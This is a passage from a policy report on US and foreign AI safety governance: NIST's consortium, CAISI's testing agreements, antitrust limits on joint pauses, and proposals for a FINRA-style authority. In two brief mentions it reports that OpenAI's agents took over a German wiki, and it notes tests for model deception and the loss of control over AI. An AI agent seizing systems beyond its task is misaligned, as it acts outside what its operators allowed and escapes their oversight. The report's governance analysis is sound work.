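AISIC grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. NIST called for members a few days later. Organisations applied by sending a letter of interest describing what they could offer (Federal Register, 2023). NIST asked those whose letters it accepted to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under a CRADA, the laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay the partner, so AISIC's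 members had to cover their own costs.

NIST wanted expertise in fields such as measuring and designing AI systems and studying how people work with them. The first members listed by NIST (2024) are much more varied than the Frontier Model Forum's. They include Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, but also Bank of America, the safety testers Apollo Research and, as a provisional member, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions.

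NIST divided the work among five groups on subjects from Biden's order: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, tests of what models can do, red teaming, and safety and security.

NIST publishes its finished guidance for anyone to use, but the law on CRADAs protects some of the material behind it. NIST may not disclose a trade secret that a member brings to the project, and it can keep some commercially sensitive joint results confidential for up to five years. A developer could therefore show NIST an unpublished safety test without exposing it to freedom of information requests. Members' access to each other's work is less clear. NIST's July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs* do not explain who may read a group's drafts or use its results before publication.

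### What the consortium produced

There is little public record of what AISIC has produced. In May 2026, NIST looked back on the consortium's first two years and credited its members with "laying a foundation for global AI metrology" (the science of measuring AI), but it did not name a guideline, dataset or test that they had completed.

NIST published several documents on AISIC's subjects during those years, but people outside the consortium did much of the work. The best known is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which lists risks of generative AI and ways to manage them. NIST drew on a public working group of more than 2,500 people, which it had set up before AISIC existed. The US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that housed the consortium, also drafted guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. It released the first version in July 2024 and, after public comment,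 a second in January 2025.

AISIC's members may have influenced these texts, but their influence is hard to separate from that of others. A developer might propose a stricter test at a consortium meeting and again in a public comment, when a NIST employee has already had the same idea. If the final guideline includes the test, a reader cannot tell whether the meeting, the comment or the employee led to its inclusion. NIST could make this clearer by recording which changes came from the consortium, without naming the companies that suggested them.

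The consortium may have achieved something despite the lack of documents crediting it, since meetings between developers and government scientists can improve a test that the scientists later publish under their own names. But without such evidence, it is impossible to show that more than 200 organisations produced better guidance than NIST's staff would have written after an ordinary public consultation.

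### New terms and a new name

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, removing the original basis for AISIC's work. The following month, Fortune (2025) discussed possible deep staff cuts at the AI Safety Institute and said they were hard to reconcile with the views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing.

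In early March, NIST sent the consortium's members a revised research agreement. According to Smith (2025) in Tech Policy Press, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The previous version had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs. The trade publication Biometric Update described a broader change, in which NIST told its partners to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives.

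The two accounts differ because an instruction to change a member's objectives might stop it from studying fairness, whereas dropping a skill from a list does not. Both, however, describe political priorities reaching scientists outside the government through a research contract. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, raised the same concern and noted that NIST had long guarded its reputation for being apolitical.

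When the AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, the Commerce Department made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows US science policy. The consortium kept "safety" in its name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium.

The new aims include promoting the use of American AI. In its formal notice, NIST (2026) based them on a 2020 law about AI research, an executive order that Trump signed in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan. A later president could cancel the order and the plan, as Trump cancelled Biden's order.

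Six task groups replaced the original five.

| Task group | What it is meant to produce |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation "zero draft" | An early draft of a standard for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation for risks and validity | Tools for NIST's programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A list of the main gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI |
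| Bias effects and limitations | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models |
| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Shared insights on how to measure AI's relevance to chemical and biological dangers |

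Red teaming and synthetic content no longer have groups of their own. The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, is the closest to the Frontier Model Forum's work. Several of the other groups have more definite products than AISIC did. A template or draft standard with a group's name on it would at least show outsiders what the members made.

It is unclear how active the consortium has been. NIST's notice in May described the research as ongoing, but two months later the agency expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that the work had slowed or stopped.

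Its current size is also uncertain. NIST's figure of more than 280 organisations is the number AISIC brought together. In late July the agency was still collecting signatures on the amended agreements, and it did not report in its announcement or FAQs how many members had signed. New organisations, including foreign ones, can apply at any time, and NIST selects qualified applicants on a first-come, first-served basis.

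The amended agreement also makes it harder for the public to learn about the consortium from its members. Members may describe their role only in a fixed statement supplied by NIST, which says that NIST does not endorse any product. They can repost NIST's announcements but must submit opinion articles to the agency for clearance before publishing them. These rules prevent a company from advertising its membership as proof that its chatbot is safe. They also make it difficult for a university or charity to complain publicly, as Access Now did when it left the Partnership on AI, if a task group ignores its advice.

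### CAISI's agreements with individual developers

CAISI also has separate agreements with individual developers that give the government access to their models for testing, whereas the consortium's members work together on general methods. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*), and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said that the older agreements continued under updated terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In late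 June, Meta was the most prominent developer without an agreement, and the White House was urging it to submit its models (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

### Singapore, South Korea and China

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency that both regulates and promotes the digital industry, set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023. The foundation's leading members, which initially included Google, IBM and Microsoft, help set its direction, while a much larger group can contribute to its testing tools or use them. It has published a governance framework for generative AI, the AI Verify toolkit, and Project Moonshot, which tests applications built on large language models. Testing is voluntary, and the code is open, so a bank in another country can run the same tests on its own chatbot without joining. The foundation warns that a system may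 still be unsafe after going through its tests.

South Korea built its consortium around a public institute that the government opened in November 2024. Twenty-four companies, universities and research organisations agreed to work with the institute on research, testing and policy. They promised to cooperate, but the agreement does not commit a company such as Naver to meet a particular safety standard. The institute publishes under its own name, and the consortium's contribution is as hard to identify as AISIC's. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, provides for the institute, giving it a firmer legal basis than its American counterpart.

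Several Chinese government ministries backed the creation of the AI Industry Alliance in 2017, and a research academy under the industry ministry runs its daily work. In December 2024 the alliance published safety commitments with 17 initial signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support safety research. Unlike the signatories of the Seoul commitments, they did not promise to publish capability thresholds.

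A company's signature is harder to interpret when government ministries back the request. A Chinese developer may have signed because refusing seemed unwise, so its signature is weak evidence of how much it cares about safety. The same pressure could make the developer more likely to keep its word, but outsiders would need evidence about its tests and releases to judge whether it has. The alliance does reach developers that the Frontier Model Forum does not.

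### What a government can add

A public agency has a stronger claim than a trade body to act for everyone affected by AI. NIST announced its consortium in a public notice, opened it to any organisation with something to contribute, and kept the decisions for itself. A trade union institute could join on the same terms as a bank, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's rules would exclude both.

Governments can also obtain access that rivals would not give each other. OpenAI would have little reason to hand Google an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, but both companies have agreed to government testing. So has xAI, which had not joined the Forum. Meta's absence in June, however, shows that not every company accepts a government invitation. CAISI can also test models in classified settings, which matters when a test would reveal how to carry out an attack.

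Another advantage is legal protection. Meserole asked Congress about public access to volunteered information. The law on CRADAs already restricts that access, at least for material that members share with NIST as part of the consortium's research, but it does not protect a warning that one developer sends directly to another.

### Dependence on the administration

Government backing also exposes a consortium to political change. AISIC's members signed up to work on "safe and trustworthy" AI under one president and received different instructions under the next, though the risks they had agreed to study remained.

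CAISI has been even less stable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November, the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still had no permanent head. It had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials said that the White House had asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more money.

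The government convener's budget is $10 million a year, about three times the Forum's revenue but an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. With so little money, it depends heavily on what companies choose to lend it, much as the Forum does.

Some of the government's newest testing is outside the center's control. An executive order from June 2026 created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Developers that take part may have to give the government a model up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because these centres do not depend on developers for money.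 Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that officials finalised the details of the tests in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework by 10 September. Keeping the test questions secret is easy to justify, but outsiders need to know who decides and what happens when a model does badly.

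### Company influence over official guidance

Companies can influence official guidance without controlling the vote. AISIC's annual fee of $1,000 was low enough for a small charity, but taking part also requires staff time. If an expert costs $250,000 a year including overheads, giving a quarter of an expert's time to one task group would cost $62,500, and covering all six new groups would cost $375,000. Google could easily afford that but many charities could not, so the companies would have more people present when a group chose its wording.

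The zero drafts give developers another opportunity to influence standards. NIST plans to pass these early texts to private standards organisations, where industry takes the lead, so a developer could help write a draft inside the consortium and then revise it outside. Some of this influence is useful, since developers know which tests are practical, and a standard that ignored their knowledge might not work. NIST could guard against the rest by publishing each zero draft alongside the standards organisation's version, so that anyone could see which requirements had become weaker.

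CAISSI has another conflict between its duties. It evaluates American companies' systems for dangers such as help with biological weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is also the industry's main contact in government, and is supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. If it found a serious flaw in an American model, it would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict that model. The government has left other checks to the developers. Under deadlines published in December 2026, six companies agreed to hire their own external auditors by the end of the month, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

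## What antitrust law lets competitors agree on

A safety agreement between developers is an agreement between rivals, unlike one that gives a government agency early access to a model, so the developers have to consider antitrust law, the American term for competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They use two main tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

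Agreements among rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking why the rivals made them. For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Both rules apply only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to stop work on a model doesn't break section 1 of the Sherman Act.

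Company lawyers are cautious because losing an antitrust case can be expensive. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can all sue. Private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so the companies would owe $300 million if subscribers proved that an agreement had cost them $100 million.

### Why safety is not automatically a defence

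In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their profession.

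A court can still consider safety if it improves competition. For example, a common test that lets a hospital compare how safely two chatbots answer medical questions gives their makers more reason to compete on safety. An agreement between the two makers to withhold a model that criminals could use to attack a power grid may do far more good, but little of that good is a benefit to competition, because most of the people it protects are not customers, and the customers have fewer products to choose from.

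### Four agreements in order of risk

Suppose company A finds a jailbreak that also works on company B's model, and sends B the prompts. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies would have a strong case, since both products become safer and neither company gives up any freedom to compete. Their case would weaken if A also shared its commercial plans. For example, if A said it had postponed its launch until June, B could use that to plan its own launch and prices.

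The Justice Department takes a strict view of such exchanges. In recent court filings in cases about turkey and frozen potato producers, described in Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), it argued that sharing sensitive information can break the law without an agreement on prices, and that combining the data into totals does not make it safe. Those cases concern commercial data, not jailbreaks, but they give developers good reason to keep business details out of their warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows members to use shared information only for safety and security.

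**Agreeing on a common test.** The rule of reason would probably also apply to an agreement on a common test. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) guarantees it for joint research contracts and standards organisations. Those that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. However, the protection for standards covers only the organisation, not the companies that take part, and the organisation's procedures must be open and balanced.

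A shared safety test raises the most concern when it shuts out competitors without a technical reason. For example, the makers of closed models could write a test that a model passes only if its developer can switch off every copy. Every openly released model would fail, however harmless. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel, argues that common safety tests are ordinarily good for competition, but he would not protect rules that exclude rivals without a technical reason.

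The antitrust risk rises sharply if companies agree not to release a model until it passes safety tests, because they are then limiting what they sell. A court might treat the agreement as a safety standard and apply the rule of reason, or treat it as a restriction of output and condemn it per se. Independent testers and criteria fixed in advance would help the companies. It would also matter whose models the agreement holds back. If company A's model fails and only A has to wait, the agreement resembles a product standard, but if A's failure also keeps company B's model off the market after it has passed, the agreement looks more like a pact to sell less. The NCRPA's protection for joint research would not help, because it excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products.

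Even a delay that the government wanted could be legally risky. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of developers that would like to offer officials more than 30 days with a new model before release. Each might refuse to wait alone for fear of losing customers, but agreeing to wait together could break the law.

**Agreeing to pause development.** In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead examines the most developed plan for such a pause, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and others stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. Felstead finds that legal risk varies greatly among the plan's four versions.

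| Version | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, with some case for the rule of reason |
| The developers sign a contract with one another | High risk of being illegal per se |
| A law requires the pause | Lawful, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

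The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause hold are standard advice for solving a collective action problem. They are also evidence of an agreement, which could be used against a developer in an antitrust case. A court might be more lenient if the danger were catastrophic and fell mainly on outsiders, but a company could not be sure of that without risking years of litigation.

### The slowdown lawsuit

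On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress to give safety work time to keep up with what models could do (Amodei, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said publicly the same day that they agreed with him. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

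The case depends largely on whether a public essay and approving replies amount to an agreement. Courts have generally refused to infer one just because rivals behave alike, and an agreement to slow down with no stated dates, limits or inspections would be vague. But the Justice Department has argued in information-sharing cases that companies act together if they accept an invitation to do so, and the plaintiffs could describe Amodei's essay as an invitation.

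### The legal position in 2026

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The withdrawal increased uncertainty, but the guidelines' firmest assurances would probably not have covered most of the leading AI developers acting together. These "safety zones" applied to companies with no more than 20% of a market between them, or to joint research that faced at least three independent rivals.

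On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines. They were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and had issued no guidance on AI security by early August. Antitrust experts were still asking for such guidance in mid-November.

Officials' remarks have done little to reassure companies. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he was open to "nuanced new approaches" but would keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that, when asked about developers' joint work against Chinese copying, he said only that his division monitored the field. In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust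 exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Companies have firmer protection when they share information about cyber threats, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts this sharing from antitrust law. The act was still in force in early December 2026, days before its expiry date. If it lapsed, sharing a software flaw would not become illegal, but companies would again rely on the rule of reason and a 2014 policy statement, in which the agencies said antitrust should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. That statement survived the withdrawal of the guidelines, but it does not stop customers or states from suing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, adds that the statement focuses on technical details such as internet addresses and does not adequately cover jailbreaks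 or poisoned training data.

### Proposals to change the law

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Congress could amend the NCRPA to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. Congress could also create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. The antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines or encourage developers to request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a particular plan. In his later article, Felstead says the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at set danger levels, though he considers it unlikely soon.

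Abbott would protect research and safety tests but not bare agreements to limit output, so his proposal would not cover most pauses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants to extend protection to everyday faults such as hallucinations, so companies could claim it much more often.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, goes further than either. It would let companies share information about listed dangers, including theft by China, help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI. It would also let them jointly delay a model's development or release after notifying the Justice Department. If sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to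 increase the overall danger.

The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing markets applies to shared information but not to delays, so a court would have to use the bill's rule about purpose to stop an abusive delay. Companies would not need approval before starting a delay, and the bill sets no maximum length. The department would have to keep the companies' notices secret, so a customer might never learn which danger had justified withholding a product.

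### The fear of a cartel

Developers could profit from a pause even if none of them believed in the danger. Suppose two developers each spend $2 billion a year competing to improve their models, and neither wins customers from the other. If they agree to stop, each saves $2 billion a year, while customers keep paying the same price for models that no longer improve. The companies save the same amount whether or not their fear is sincere, so it is hard for an outsider to tell a safety pause from a cartel.

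*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The plan for a joint standards authority has drawn a similar charge.

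Most of the antitrust specialists who answered questions for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. Another objected that weighing safety against competition was beyond the agencies' expertise and would invite other industries to seek the same treatment for their own good causes. A third preferred regulating AI in advance.

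Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division until February 2026, nevertheless supports the bill. In a statement published by Senator Banks's office in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), she accepted that information sharing between rivals can harm competition but judged the exemption well designed to limit that harm. Google, which would benefit from the bill, also supports it.

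### Obstacle or excuse?

Meserole gave the most specific evidence that antitrust law has stopped cooperation, though he was speaking for companies that want clearer law. He told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum's members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. A Just Security article, written by people who helped shape the bill, adds that developers' employees often privately cite their lawyers' fears. It acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalry may also keep companies apart.

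Other examples are harder to interpret. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already available to the public. Felstead thinks this may reflect antitrust fears, but even without antitrust law, each company would have had a commercial reason not to show an unreleased product to its closest rival.

Developers have also cooperated a good deal under the existing law. All six Forum members signed their information-sharing agreement three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines. When Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

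Antitrust law is the weakest excuse for inaction when a company could act alone. OpenAI needed no rival's agreement to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki, and any developer can lengthen its own tests. The excuse is also weak for slow projects such as a common test, because companies have time to seek a business review letter. The letter can take months, which is too long for an urgent warning but not for a standard that takes a year to write. Joint delays and pauses carry real legal risk, and a lawyer could reasonably advise against them.

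### How EU law differs

The EU's main rule, Article 101 of its treaty, bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. A joint pause would probably be a restriction "by object", the closest EU equivalent to per se illegality. Companies can still defend such an agreement if they show that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause that mainly protected people who were not customers would not easily meet these conditions.

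In the EU, a 2023 regulation automatically exempts joint research, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and the exemption does not cover limits on output. Fines for violations can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, though customers who sue recover only their actual losses. European developers have less need for some private agreements because the AI Act already requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks.

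## Plans for a self-regulatory authority modelled on financial regulation

In 2026, FINRA, the regulator of American brokerage firms, became the model for a series of AI proposals. More than 3,000 competing brokerage firms follow a common rulebook without the antitrust risk that AI developers would face by agreeing on one, because Congress wrote self-regulation for brokers into law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a version of FINRA for AI without such a law.

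### How FINRA works

The SEC has governed financial markets through self-regulatory organisations since 1934, according to Thomas. Congress did not generally require brokers to join one until 1983, as Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy points out in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). FINRA is now the only one brokers can register with, so a firm that dislikes its rules cannot switch to a more lenient one, or leave FINRA and keep trading.

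FINRA's rules cover matters such as treatment of customers, supervision of staff, record-keeping and fraud. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A full rewrite first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

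FINRA can punish a firm that has cheated its customers and order it to repay them. The firm can appeal first within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to the courts. If FINRA does nothing, the SEC can bring its own case. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how the SEC has gradually taken more control over FINRA's rules and decisions.

The Frontier Model Forum has almost none of the powers of a financial self-regulatory authority. It charges fees, but it cannot require developers to join, its guidance is not binding, and it has no inspectors, published penalties or government supervisor.

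FINRA's record shows that a regulator can have such powers but use them sparingly. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over small investors. Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief, said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG, a securities litigation consultancy, counted at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label.

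Bennett's complaint would matter even more in AI. If a developer gained $200 million by skipping a month of required tests and had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $800 million to make skipping unprofitable. Anthropic could probably afford even that, since it went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An order to withdraw the model would be a stronger deterrent.

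### From a law student's article to the White House

In April, Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed that Congress create a supervising agency, require every frontier developer to join a self-regulatory organisation, and make the Frontier Model Forum that organisation. In his example, the developer of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to send the Forum the results of further tests before releasing it. If the results were poor, the Forum could demand more safeguards or block the release. If the developer released the model without completing the process, the Forum could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. The Forum would need far more than its current $3 million a year to do this, and it would also need the independent directors that Thomas would add to its board.

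Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, links to Thomas's article and proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, under federal oversight. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Frontier models could initially be defined as those trained using 10^26 operations, until NIST or the FARO wrote a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Google suggested that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise the FARO.

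At first, an outside auditor would check once a year for the FARO whether a company had followed its own frontier AI framework, so a company with a weak framework could easily pass. Companies could respond to the findings before the auditor completed the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary. Audits against common safety standards would come later.

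The other two companies now planning SAFA had first proposed giving government agencies the main role. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for strengthening CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier safety. Amodei wanted binding regulation by an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models.

On 14 July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers voluntarily submit their models to a standards body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could follow the proposal by submitting a model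 only three days before release.

Hassabis wanted the body to define frontier models by their benchmark scores and to update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult developers on the first tests and later write its own secret ones, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted most board members to be independent and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

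The essay won unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and both Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred the idea to direct government control. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who was more critical, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear plan for making them compulsory, along with independent audits.

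Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. Its story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The regulator would report to the SEC and was meant to reassure both banks worried about cyberattacks and developers frustrated by improvised measures such as the export controls on Fable 5. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator and what tests it would require. The SEC was also a debatable choice because, as Thomas argues, it knows how to supervise self-regulatory organisations but lacks the expertise to judge a model's biological or cyber risks.

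### How SAFA lost its supervisor

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The order stalled after opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to 李, a Chinese journalist who summarised The Information's reporting. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. Stan relays that the order lacked support inside the administration. The two explanations are compatible, since Gold reported that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against a standards body.

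The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the companies' discussions began before Amodei's essay of 12 September. By 24 September they had a working name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. In June or July, none of the three had publicly proposed a body without a government supervisor.

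By early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any other members. They had approached Sriram Krishnan about the top job, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. The working group had also discussed senior posts for Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden.

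The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Christiano knows the field well, but his board seat would tie him to one of the companies whose models SAFA's standards would cover. The group had not yet contacted everyone on its list, so the names are better evidence of the kind of leader it wanted than of who will lead SAFA.

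Since September, no government supervisor for SAFA has emerged. In early October, Trump chose the leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Euronews reported in November that the former CAISI, an obvious candidate for the role, had no head (*Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories that month. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of December, so those auditors may start work before SAFA exists to certify them.

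### What SAFA would do

The reported plan gives SAFA four main tasks:

- **Testing:** It would set standards for outsiders' tests of models before release.
- **Incidents:** It would write rules on how developers report safety and security failures. OpenAI said it lacked such a standard when its agents took over a German wiki.
- **Existing promises:** It would spell out what developers must do to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made. It could, for example, put a number on the "significant" help with a biological weapon that the Frontier Model Forum's guidance leaves undefined.
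- **Auditors:** It would decide who is qualified to inspect a developer or its models.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has enough resources and want SAFA to run additional tests. These could fill gaps in the government's work, but a developer might then have to give two organisations access to an unreleased model. If the two reached different conclusions, the developer could publicise the more favourable one.

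The definition of a frontier developer is just as unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how the standards could bind a company that never joined.

The companies also have not said what SAFA could do if a developer failed a test and released its model anyway. SAFA could withdraw a certificate, publish the result or expel the company, but these penalties would hurt only if customers cared about them. Thomas suggests that the government could make compliance with approved standards a condition of federal contracts. A developer with large government contracts would have a strong reason to comply, but one that sold mainly to consumers could still ignore the standards. SAFA's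 members could give it more power by signing a contract that let it hold back their models, though an agreement to limit sales would carry serious antitrust risk.

The table compares the reported plan for SAFA with Thomas's July design, the most detailed proposal for a supervised body.

| Feature | SAFA, as reported | Supervised body, as Thomas designs it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None | An act of Congress |
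| Government supervisor | None | An agency built from part of CAISI |
| Membership | Undecided | Compulsory for US frontier developers |
| Who defines "frontier" | SAFA | The supervisor, starting at 10^26 training operations |
| Board | Not announced | Independent members outnumber industry members by two or three |
| Rules | SAFA writes them | The body writes them, but the supervisor must approve them and can write its own if the body fails to act |
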